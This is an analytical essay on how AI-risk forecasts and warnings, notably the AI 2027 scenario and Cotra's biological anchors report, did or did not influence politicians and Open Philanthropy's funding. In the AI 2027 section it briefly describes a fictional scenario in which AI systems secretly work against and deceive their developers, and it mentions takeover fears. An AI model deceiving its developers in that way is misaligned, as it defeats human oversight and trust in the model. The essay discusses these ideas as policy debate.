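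British politicians were still quoting the sentence more than two years later. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026), Lord Goldsmith said that hundreds of experts had "recently" signed it. Another peer quoted only the first half, which leaves out pandemics and nuclear war, and then argued that AI should be *the* global priority.

That peer also shortened a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The full phrase, as the House of Lords Library gives it in the question for debate, was "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems", but the peer left out "potential future". The question cited the MI5 warning as the reason for asking what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. It did not cite the statement or any survey as a reason.

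### What senators repeated

American senators heard similar warnings, and *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines which beliefs about AI they went on to express. The study covers about 15 hours of testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes to find common ways of understanding AI.

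Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must lead so that American values prevail. None of the three concerns extinction, and the third is close to the race narrative behind the proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project.

A claim about AI's benefits also lost its qualification between the two hearings. At the first, Sam Altman said that OpenAI hoped to help cure cancer one day but that its systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

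Leach shows that executives and senators expressed the same beliefs, but some of her examples can't show that the senators got them from the executives. She quotes William Dally of the chip company Nvidia saying that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons also spoke about Chinese AI four hearings before the executive she quotes on the "Chinese model". Leach counts 21 witnesses in one place and 16 in another, so the ten from industry were either just under half or just over three-fifths of the total. Neither share fits her description of the witnesses as "overwhelmingly" from the industry.

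There is good evidence that senators heard about extinction, and that it had a place on the agenda, even though it is absent from her themes. The witnesses at the second hearing, in July 2023, were Dario Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. The introduction to a *partial transcript of recent senate hearing* on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that the hearing dealt "a surprising amount" with existential risk. However, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Hearing 118-108* (2023) lists only five senators as present. In December, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, devoted a forum to the long-term risks of AI and "preventing doomsday scenarios", according to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023).

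Blumenthal, one of the legislators in Leach's study, thought that superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away". But he also believed that development was unstoppable, and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." A legislator can accept an alarming forecast and still not act on it if another belief makes action seem pointless.

### From surveys to famous names

Politicians quoted individual scientists from the start. In July 2023, Viscount Chandos repeated Hinton's remark that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence" and added that other peers had already cited Hinton (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). By 2025 and 2026, politicians were quoting odds given by named scientists and executives more often than survey results.

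These estimates differ in the outcomes and periods they cover. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. It listed this alongside Hinton's 10–20%, Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20% and Amodei's 25%. Hubinger's figure has a time limit, and Amodei's was for things going very badly, which need not mean extinction. Yet in the January 2026 Lords debate, a peer presented odds from Amodei as the chance of AI "destroying humanity", according to Parallel Parliament.

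The outcome a probability refers to can change even within one conversation. Citizen Portal's summary of a congressional hearing, *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk*, describes the chair asking whether the figure of 10–20% was exaggerated. The witness answered that the risk was probably "a lot higher than 20%", but he described that risk as "we basically end civilization as we know it", which people could survive.

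Citing a survey at least limits a speaker to the middle of a range of opinion, whereas a speaker who quotes individuals can choose almost any number. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives examples from well-known computer scientists that range from Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to Yann LeCun's estimate of practically zero. It also reports a survey in which many AI experts had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety. Some people will therefore trust a scientist who has studied the danger over thousands who have not, but those who study it most may have been the most worried to begin with. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 researchers because they suspected that "a few powerful voices" dominated the debate and might not represent the field. Their survey is larger than the one from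 2023, but Grace puts its response rate at only 4%.

Executives' estimates of the odds of catastrophe also appeal to politicians because a company that warns about its own product seems to be speaking against its interest. But it is not always clear whether such a warning hurts or helps the company. Axios noted that some people took Hubinger's post for "fear marketing", weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

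Senator Bernie Sanders gave the clearest reason of any legislator for proposing a law during the same episode in September 2026. According to the news site Common Dreams, he said that "the very people building this technology" admitted that it could threaten humanity's future, and "That is why I will soon be introducing legislation to ban superintelligence." He cited the builders' warnings and no survey. But he had joined Representative Greg Casar the week before in an effort to ban AI that surpasses human cognition, and he had been warning about AI's effects on society for longer, so the new warnings probably gave him a better argument for a bill he already wanted.

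## AI 2027 and what officials have said about it

JD Vance referred to *AI 2027* in May 2025 without naming it, and he proposed no measure in response, whereas Bernie Sanders quoted AI developers' warnings to argue for a bill. Vance's remark is nonetheless the best evidence that the scenario reached the top of the American government. Admirers of the scenario think it made loss of control over AI a subject that a vice president could discuss, while critics think it gave him another reason to race China.

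### The interview in Rome

Vance was speaking to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat at the American embassy in Rome. Catholic News Agency (2025) reported on the interview on 21 May. Six days earlier, Douthat had published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author.

*AI #117*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Vance's comments on AI at length. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in jobs and thought AI would make workers more productive, as cash machines had done for bank tellers. He was more worried that teenagers would prefer chatbots to each other, and that the world might "very soon" have no cybersecurity. He then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", and added that he hadn't listened to the podcast.

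Douthat asked whether the American government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and mentioned the arms race as an obstacle. Vance replied, "The honest answer to that is that I don't know." He then asked, if America paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" and said Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He next brought up Pope Leo and said the church was better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership on AI.

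Vance's remark is good evidence that he had come across AI 2027, because Douthat hadn't asked what he had been reading. "The guy that you had on" fits Kokotajlo, whose interview with Douthat had just come out. Vance also admitted to skipping the podcast, which makes it less likely that he was trying to please his host.

It is much weaker evidence that the scenario changed his mind. Vance repeated no detail from it, and the slow pace of change he expects is close to the opposite of its forecast. It was Douthat who raised the idea of a pause, and he brought up the arms race in the same question.

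### Two readings of one answer

Vice President Vance's statement that he doesn't know whether the country could pause AI development can be read hopefully, because Washington usually treats AI as a race with China. thezvi found the answer "a lot better than I would have expected" and interpreted it as an opening bid, in which America would pause if it had to and China did the same. That interpretation is generous, because Vance offered no terms.

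The blogger SE Gyges, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, drew the opposite conclusion. Gyges wrote that if the authors wanted people like Vance to see a pause as more than a gift to China, the scenario "appears to have failed completely". Gyges blames the writing, in which the thriller about an arms race with China overshadows the part about safety. An official could finish the scenario remembering mainly that China was close behind.

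Vance's earlier position helps to test both readings. In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, he told a summit in Paris that America would lead in AI and resist excessive regulation (Soliman, 2025, *JD Vance Unveils America's AI Doctrine*). A politician with those views would have mentioned China when asked about pausing, whether or not he had read *AI 2027*. The turn to China therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence that the scenario made him keener to race. His "I don't know" is slightly more informative, because someone who had never taken loss of control seriously could easily have said no, but politicians also say it to get past awkward questions.

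Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* describes Vance's interview as a pitch to people in the technology industry who feared regulation, a reading in which the AI 2027 scenario hardly matters. It also points out that the number of bank tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. Reading the interview as a pitch explains Vance's remarks on jobs well, but not why he would volunteer that he had read a document about AI taking over.

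### What the administration did next

If the scenario shaped policy, some of its unusual ideas should appear in the administration's actions. Those ideas are hard to identify because *AI 2027* is a story with two endings, not a list of proposals. In one ending, the leading American company races on. In the other, it slows down after discovering that its AI is working against it, and the government centralises computing power and brings in outside oversight. The authors said the slowdown ending was not their recommendation. A few weeks after publication, they were still only thinking about writing policy proposals.

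The administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It called for research on understanding and controlling AI, and for government tests of the national security risks of the most advanced models. Both ideas were common in AI policy long before the scenario, so their inclusion is weak evidence that the drafters got them from it. The plan was mostly about faster innovation, more data centres and exports of American AI, and it had no mechanism for slowing AI development.

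Vance's position changed visibly about a year after the Rome interview. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes him as a champion of deregulation who grew more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos, an Anthropic model. The company had withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Vance told the heads of the AI companies, "We all need to work together on this."

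The White House then drafted an executive order on advanced models and invited company leaders to a signing ceremony in May 2026. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a few last-minute phone calls stopped the order, even though it included no mandatory powers. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, names David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as key lobbyists against it.

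President Trump issued a revised AI executive order on 2 June. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) explains that the order set up a voluntary programme that gives the government access to the most advanced models 30 days in advance, so that it can look for weaknesses in federal systems and critical infrastructure. The post traces the order to Mythos.

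Early access for the government is the closest the administration has come to the scenario's ideas, and it still isn't very close. In *AI 2027* the danger comes from systems that a company uses internally, and mostly in secret, to speed up its own research. A programme built around upcoming releases could miss such a system. The order is also about hackers, whereas the scenario is about AI that deceives its developers.

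The timing also favours Mythos as the explanation. Vance had read the scenario by May 2025 but showed no change for about a year, then changed soon after a briefing on that model. The scenario could still have prepared him to take the briefing seriously. In Rome, long before Mythos existed, he was already worried about cybersecurity, and he mentioned the scenario immediately after raising that concern. This is consistent with Weiss's gradual reframing, but also with the effect of a year of ordinary intelligence briefings on hacking.

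By September 2026 Vance's position was less clear. On the 2nd, Lotz (2026) reported that he saw some "spiritual dark energy" around AI. Later that month Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that the industry must slow down, which made Douthat's hypothetical question something like a real request. Vance rejected it, saying that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026). Trump called the concerns a "hoax" (Global News, 2026).

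Neither reading of the Rome interview predicts this answer very well. In the reported remarks, Vance objected to the motives of the companies asking. He didn't argue that China would overtake a country that paused, and he didn't treat loss of control as an open question.

On 29 September Vance went further, saying of "Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the Terminator films, "That's actually not gonna happen" (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026). He complained of "doomerism", named hacking as the most obvious harmful use of advanced models, and wanted to rely on competition and existing product liability rules before building a large new regulatory system. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the view that *AI 2027* had persuaded him of its central danger, though they don't strictly contradict what he said in Rome, since Douthat had told him to leave the full Skynet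 scenario aside.

On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Within a week he had also created a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vance, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Because the order uses "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI, the scenario's most important word will now appear throughout government documents, and its appearance there is not evidence that the scenario influenced them.

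### The argument over the dates

The other official whose reaction is on record, Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who called imminent AGI a distraction, was hostile. In late 2025 Kokotajlo said publicly that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that AGI is near, responded with a post, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, in which he wrote that Krishnan was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods".

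That phrase is Marcus's paraphrase, and it may make Krishnan sound more let down by the forecast than he was. An official might complain of being misled because he had believed the forecast, or because he had always disliked it and welcomed a chance to criticize it. The complaint proves little more than that Krishnan knew of the scenario.

Marcus called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out, but he later argued that America had built its "entire national policy" around the idea behind it. He is claiming that decisions changed, which is far more than the authors claim. His evidence is that the scenario's talking points resembled Washington's and that the White House seemed to take its cues from podcasts that had welcomed the authors. The Paris speech weakens his argument because it shows that the administration was committed to winning in AI before the scenario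 existed.

The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The authors said they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, and listed their median dates over the years. AGI here means AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
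|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft of the scenario | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The title therefore matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but not when it published. Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the new medians with 2027, which the team had considered the most likely single year. Kokotajlo's own median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026.

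AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* had explained the gap between the two measures soon after publication. Suppose a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and any of them would delay AI. Each is unlikely, so the most plausible story includes none of them. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so some delay is more likely than not. The same reasoning applies to the plot. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in the scenario develop.

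The record supports the authors' account of what they believed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the post that launched the scenario, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The authors' case for blaming the press for the misunderstanding is weaker, and they partly admit this by conceding that they hadn't reported their medians very prominently. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* did tell readers that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected a later date, but few people who saw only the headline, or only the scenario's title, would have known this.

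*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines, after the team had pushed its dates back in 2025. Anyone in government who treated that delay as final was relying on a forecast that has since changed.

### Influence by discredit

A forecast can also affect policy by making the concern behind it look foolish. Most officials have no time to study whether advanced AI can be kept under control, so they judge the people raising the concern, often by their most famous prediction. Once that prediction seems to have failed, a colleague who opposes new rules can quote it, and an official who wants to test AI models must then defend AI 2027 before discussing the tests.

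The inference is a bad one, because a delay of two or three years is very little evidence about whether AI will be controllable, and if anything it gives a government more time to prepare. But the inference is still persuasive, and being right later may not repair a forecaster's credibility. A reader of the authors' blog made this point to Kokotajlo with the example of Peter Schiff, an investment broker who warned of the American housing bubble before 2008. Television networks invited him on constantly after the crash, then lost interest once people decided he was a crank.

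Krishnan's complaint is only a critical citation. To show that the revised dates changed a decision, a researcher would need to find a measure that officials were ready to support but dropped because *AI 2027* had embarrassed the measure's supporters. The best-known measure to stall was the order of May 2026, and accounts attribute its collapse to lobbying by technology executives. Krishnan and his colleagues already opposed heavy regulation, so the revision probably gave them a better talking point without changing their position.

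### Whom the authors were writing for

When a blog reader asked the AI Futures Project who its audience was, the team answered that its first priority was to get the ideas right and its second was to explain them engagingly to a wide audience. "Targeting specific powerful groups is maybe third priority," it wrote. The team talks to people in government and to partisans on both sides, but leaves most advocacy to others. It said this strategy "seems to have worked historically", but that it was open to being convinced otherwise.

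Saying that AI 2027 "worked" probably means that people paid attention to it. In the first few weeks, the authors counted almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 views of one interview, and they gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. They joked that their goal had been to get a dancing cartoon girl on a screen in a San Francisco bar, and that interest from policymakers was "just icing on the cake". These figures are impressive for a long document about AI forecasting, but they don't show how many visitors read it, and the joke suggests that the authors did not consider a change in government policy the main test.

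Authors can't easily judge their own influence, even when they are honest about it. They hear from readers who were moved enough to write or to invite them somewhere, and almost never from an official who read ten pages and carried on as before. They also can't see what an official would have done without them. Admirers have the same problems, and some of them write essays for a living and would like essays to be influential. thezvi reported Vance's remark under the heading "Write That Essay", and quoted the writer Patrick McKenzie calling it "another win for the essay meta", meaning the strategy of influencing powerful people by publishing essays.

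McKenzie's better argument is that politicians will get their information from somewhere, and a careful essay may displace a worse source. That could be true even if the essay changes no decisions.

Government records could settle much of this. Emails in Vance's office would show who sent him the scenario and what they said about it, and his briefing notes from before and after April 2025 would show whether loss of control was a new subject. The early drafts of the 2026 order may be the most valuable records. If one of them had a passage on AI systems that automate research inside a company, and it was removed after the phone calls in May, then the scenario or something like it influenced the drafting much more than the final text suggests. Anyone who says that *AI 2027* influenced Congress or a foreign government should likewise be able to name a speaker, a hearing and a date.

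The public can't request a vice president's records until five years after the administration ends, which for Vance means 2034. Before then, a researcher could interview the staff who prepared him for his trip to Rome.

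## Insiders' accounts of the biological anchors report and Open Philanthropy's funding

A private foundation can keep its files closed permanently, so research into whether Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report influenced Open Philanthropy's funding depends heavily on insiders' accounts. Several insiders discussed the question publicly in December 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on two internet forums and asked them to prove him wrong.

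### The charge

Yudkowsky charged that two beliefs had been "in effective control" of the foundation's money. The first was a median AI forecast of about thirty years, as in Cotra's report, and the second was that the chance of AI ruining humanity was below 10%. As an example of the second, he cited a report by Joe Carlsmith, another of the foundation's researchers, which put the risk at about 5%. His own evidence was his recollection that foundation staff had told him in person that the two reports were representative, and that views of this kind would determine whether his institute, MIRI, got money.

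He wanted replies to provide evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial sums before ChatGPT, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. It would not be enough to show that staff had been free to disagree, or that the foundation had publicly conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036.

Yudkowsky was right to ask about decisions rather than opinions, but his standard doesn't account for the fact that a funder can spend most of its money preparing for something it considers unlikely.

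### What the insiders replied

Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, said that as of November 2021 he gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and at least a 10% chance by 2036. He could sympathise with people who put the 2036 figure as high as 40–50%. A chance of 10–50% by 2036, he wrote, "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". He said he had spent a lot of time asking what the foundation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He compared this to financial trading, in which a trader has to decide what to buy and how to hedge but doesn't need a precise price forecast.

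Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, went further, writing that most of the foundation's AI safety money seemed to him to be aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's two figures, because many staff thought those scenarios were easier to influence. He wrote that doing whatever was best for a world with AI more than thirty years away and a risk below 10% would have "massively changed" the foundation's AI safety work. This is a claim about changed decisions, the fourth level of influence, but Shlegeris acknowledged that he had given evidence for only some of his claims.

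One respondent, a former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, agreed with Yudkowsky about the foundation's beliefs but denied that they had made much difference to technical grants. The researcher thought it reasonable to ascribe to the foundation, around 2020, a median timeline of about thirty years and a risk estimate of about 10%. But the researcher argued that people almost always prefer to act on the more urgent scenarios, and cited Shlegeris's comment for this argument, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

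### Why the median may hardly matter

A funder can expect AI to arrive late and still prepare for it to arrive early. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and two applicants. One would work on making current AI systems safe, which helps only if AI arrives within 15 years. The other would train new professors, which helps only if AI arrives later. If AI arrives early, few other people will have worked on its dangers, so the first project lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. If AI arrives late, thousands of others will have had time to help, so the second project lowers that chance by only 0.05 points.

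| Funder | Chance that AI comes within 15 years | Value of the fast project | Value of the slow project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects AI late | 20% | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| Expects AI early | 60% | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The two funders' median forecasts may differ by decades, yet both choose the fast project. The funder who expects AI late would switch only if it put the chance of an early arrival below one in eleven.

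This result depends on the assumption that work on the early scenario is ten times as effective. If it were only three times as effective, the funder who expects AI late would choose the professors (0.04 against 0.03), while the other funder would still choose the fast project. The probability also affects how much a foundation spends on AI. If a grant for pandemic preparedness were worth 0.2 points on the same scale, the first funder would drop both AI projects and the second would keep the fast one. The insiders' argument therefore explains the foundation's choice of AI projects better than the size of its AI budget.

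Even the choice of projects may have depended on timelines more than the insiders suggest. Karnofsky recalled that many people with the shortest timelines wanted the foundation to fund alignment research more aggressively and put less effort into policy. Some also wanted it to treat the amount of money it gave away as a measure of success. He thinks doing what they wanted would often have led to worse decisions. But if he remembers their wishes correctly, a foundation run by them would have made different grants.

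The date may also have mattered little because the foundation had few good projects to choose between, so it could support both applicants in the example. In his 2022 review of the report on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicted that it would affect millions of dollars in funding. He joked that anyone with a promising research programme, whether it would pay off in five years or thirty, would immediately receive a six- or seven-figure sum.

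### What the older documents show

Some of these memories are nine years old, so documents from the time are a useful check on them. In May 2016, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the foundation planned to make AI risk a major priority that year. In a passage that Shlegeris quoted, Karnofsky put the chance of such AI within twenty years above 10%. He wrote that AI would probably still be one of the foundation's focus areas without that belief, but that the belief was important for giving it such a high priority.

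Karnofsky stated this reason long before anyone could know how the forecasts would turn out. It supports the insiders' main point, because he was acting on a one-in-ten chance rather than a median. But it also shows that a belief about timelines affected how much the foundation cared about AI.

The belief could not have come from Cotra's report, which she wrote four years later. The report therefore fails a hoop test as a cause of the decision to make AI a priority. If any of the foundation's forecasting work contributed, a better candidate is the short study of AI timelines that Muehlhauser did for its investigation of AI risk.

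Cotra's report influenced Karnofsky's beliefs about timelines. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, which he wrote before ChatGPT, he called its method the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his timelines, meaning the largest influence apart from his trust in other people's judgement. His own median was about 2060, which he didn't simply adopt from the report, and he knew several people who had read the same analysis and concluded that AI was 15 years away or less. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he explained that he valued the method for limiting the range of plausible dates. He reasoned that if companies could afford to build such AI by brute force in a certain year, they would probably have found that route or a cheaper one by then.

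The probability that Karnofsky says mattered most for grants barely changed. In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%, and in 2021, after Cotra's report, he said it was "at least 10%". The report may have made him more confident in that figure or kept him from lowering it, but it gave him no new reason for urgency.

Tom Davidson, another researcher at the foundation, published a report in 2023 on AI takeoff, meaning how quickly AI would go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. According to the former CHAI researcher, it implied significantly shorter timelines than Cotra's report because it accounted for AI speeding up its own development. It came out two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic could suspect that the foundation had delayed it until short timelines were widely accepted.

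Someone who did much of the engineering for the study replied that Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and the report was almost final well before ChatGPT. The former CHAI researcher added that a dysfunctional organisation could hardly have noticed the change in public mood, revised its strategy and released a suppressed report within two months. These accounts make suppression unlikely, and the spreadsheet's file history could confirm the dates. However, Davidson's work doesn't meet Yudkowsky's standard, because the foundation had not promoted it before ChatGPT and nobody in the exchange named a grant it had influenced.

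In a 2024 list of its staff's main writings on AI, Open Philanthropy said it had no "institutional view" on the subject because its staff often disagreed. The list includes Cotra's and Davidson's reports. The statement fits the testimony, but it doesn't settle who was in control, since the few people who approve grants can share a view that their colleagues reject.

Lists of grants are an incomplete record of where the money went. One participant searched Open Philanthropy's grants for funding behind some AI forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher, had commissioned. The participant found none, and concluded that the foundation probably hadn't paid for them. Steinhardt replied that it had, and guessed that it had paid the forecasting company directly. Even with a complete list, it would be hard to tell when a grantmaker expected advanced AI to arrive.

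Yudkowsky had also accused effective altruists in Oxford of believing AGI would come late. The philosopher Toby Ord answered with records in the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. In 2017 Ord had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, to draw charts of when they expected AGI, without seeing each other's answers. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a middle value of 2034. These charts are much better evidence than a memory and count heavily against Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford, but they do not show what happened to Open Philanthropy's money.

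### Conformity and secrecy

Yudkowsky had a stronger argument, and the example of the two funders is not evidence against it. He wrote that if a funder says AI is probably far off and probably won't kill everyone, but offers money for papers just in case, the resulting papers tend to do more harm than good. The funder selects people who share its views, and researchers know what it wants to hear. The foundation's beliefs could therefore have shaped the field even if no grantmaker ever used a median date to choose between projects.

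The former CHAI researcher remembered someone from the foundation refusing to share their view on a certain question with CHAI's researchers, because they didn't want grantees to adapt to it. The CHAI researcher had found this frustrating and argued with them. This specific memory of one conversation shows that the foundation recognised the danger. The researcher admitted that some grantees may have conformed anyway. Some communities had also deferred to the foundation a great deal, though the researcher thought this was mostly because of its reputation for good thinking, not its money.

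Yudkowsky gave the example of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, who had badly underestimated AI progress. He suspected they had worked out what the foundation wanted to hear. Another participant pointed out that the foundation's staff had expected faster progress than the superforecasters. Cotra had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, while superforecasters in a 2022 tournament expected the largest run of 2030 to cost $100 million. If the superforecasters had been trying to please the foundation, they should have given higher figures.

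Yudkowsky replied that an institution may secretly want its critics to disagree in a certain direction. That can't be ruled out, but a theory that explains both agreement and disagreement gets little support from either. He conceded that the superforecasters might have been worse at forecasting AI than he had thought.

The accounts of secrecy are harder to assess. One participant recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with the foundation on AI or whom it treated as senior advisers. The speakers took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that it was important to get involved in AI, but not that AI was dangerous.

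If this memory is accurate, people close to the foundation were less sceptical of AI arriving early than the public record suggests. That counts against the claim that long timelines determined the foundation's funding. But it partly supports Yudkowsky's other complaint, because these people held the views he wanted the foundation to promote and kept them private.

The participant named neither speaker, so nobody else can check the story. Another participant wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they have to keep secret. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but it lets the author prove later what the text said. A hash published in 2018 would be far better evidence of what someone believed then than a recollection from 2025.

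Two other sources make the story more plausible, though neither identifies the speakers. In the 2016 essay, quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Karnofsky named Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah as the technical advisers he had spoken to most about AI. He called them close friends and warned of the risk of relying on them too heavily. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leader of the effective altruism movement, recalled that around 2017 close advisers to foundation staff had timelines of 10–20 years. His impression was that people around the foundation generally expected AI earlier than forecast in Cotra's report.

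MacAskill also described a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", when a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AI might be only five years away. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs from Google DeepMind, had already alarmed people. Yudkowsky's rule of ignoring opinions formed after ChatGPT therefore excludes reactions to ChatGPT but not reactions to these earlier programs.

### From Cotra's spreadsheet to *AI 2027*

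There is better evidence that Cotra's report influenced another forecaster than that it influenced grants. Daniel Kokotajlo said that he went through her spreadsheet, replaced each number with one he thought more accurate, and ended with a median of about 2030. A participant recalled Kokotajlo saying in a 2022 talk, "I stand on the shoulders of Ajeya Cotra", and Kokotajlo confirmed that he sees his work that way.

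The model's structure allows such a large change. As long as spending doubles every two years, Cotra's assumed trends bring the date forward by seven or eight years for every thousandfold cut in the computation needed. Kokotajlo thought Cotra had overestimated the computation needed and that it would fall faster than she projected. Alexander's changes had led to a date of about 2065, which was 35 years later than Kokotajlo's.

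Yudkowsky saw this flexibility as a flaw. He argued that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people probably start with an intuition and then look for numbers that fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to say how much. He agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions and said he did this himself. Another participant thought that Kokotajlo's models were "obviously not building on Cotra's thing" and found it strange that he gave her credit.

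Kokotajlo is a fairly good witness here, because forecasters have little reason to exaggerate how much someone else's work influenced them. He had also praised the report before this argument, in a comment that called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and said that everyone's timelines should come from variations on its model. But there is no record of his median before he opened the spreadsheet, so nobody can tell how far the report shifted it.

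The report also had more to do with the date in *AI 2027* than with the scenario's form. Kokotajlo said that the project was inspired by *What 2026 Looks Like*, an unfinished story he published in 2021. Although the report's median was in the 2050s, it probably contributed to the scenario, in which superintelligence arrives in 2027.

Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence of influence. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast credits Cotra with introducing "time horizons", a term now common in discussions of AI progress. METR uses the term for the length of tasks an AI system can complete, whereas Cotra used it for how long a system waits for feedback while learning. The two ideas are related, but METR could have arrived at its measure without her report.

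### How far to trust the witnesses

Most of these witnesses belong to the same small community, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. In a study for the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, argue that people interested in effective altruism and existential risk have formed a single "epistemic community" around AI safety, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four ways the community sustains itself and develops and spreads its ideas: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Its members then carry these ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

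The dispute about Open Philanthropy involves most of these practices. Cotra's report was a forecast, people argued about it on forums, and Yudkowsky cited a competition in which the foundation offered prizes for essays that challenged its views on AI. He complained that all the money went to arguments for later dates or lower risk. Beliefs can spread through such a community in many ways, so a grantmaker and a researcher may share an AI timeline that neither got from the report. Ahmed and colleagues describe these ways but don't test whether any forecast changed a grant.

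Several witnesses also have a stake in the answer. Karnofsky co-founded the foundation and was defending his own decisions. He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The former CHAI researcher had worked at a centre the foundation funded. Yudkowsky's institute had funding at stake, and he believed his criticism of Cotra's report had almost no effect on the foundation.

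Their concessions are therefore the most reliable part of the exchange. Karnofsky now puts the chance of transformative AI above 50% by about 2031, and he accepted that his earlier timelines might count as bad. The former CHAI researcher confirmed that the foundation's typical median had been about thirty years. Yudkowsky was right about what the foundation believed, and the disagreement is about what effect those beliefs had.

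Hindsight may bias the rest. Short timelines are now respectable, so anyone who spent money on AI safety in 2018 has a reason to remember having planned for them. The 2016 essay makes this somewhat less likely in Karnofsky's case. However, he provided no planning documents for his ten-, five- and three-year scenarios, which would be valuable evidence if they exist.

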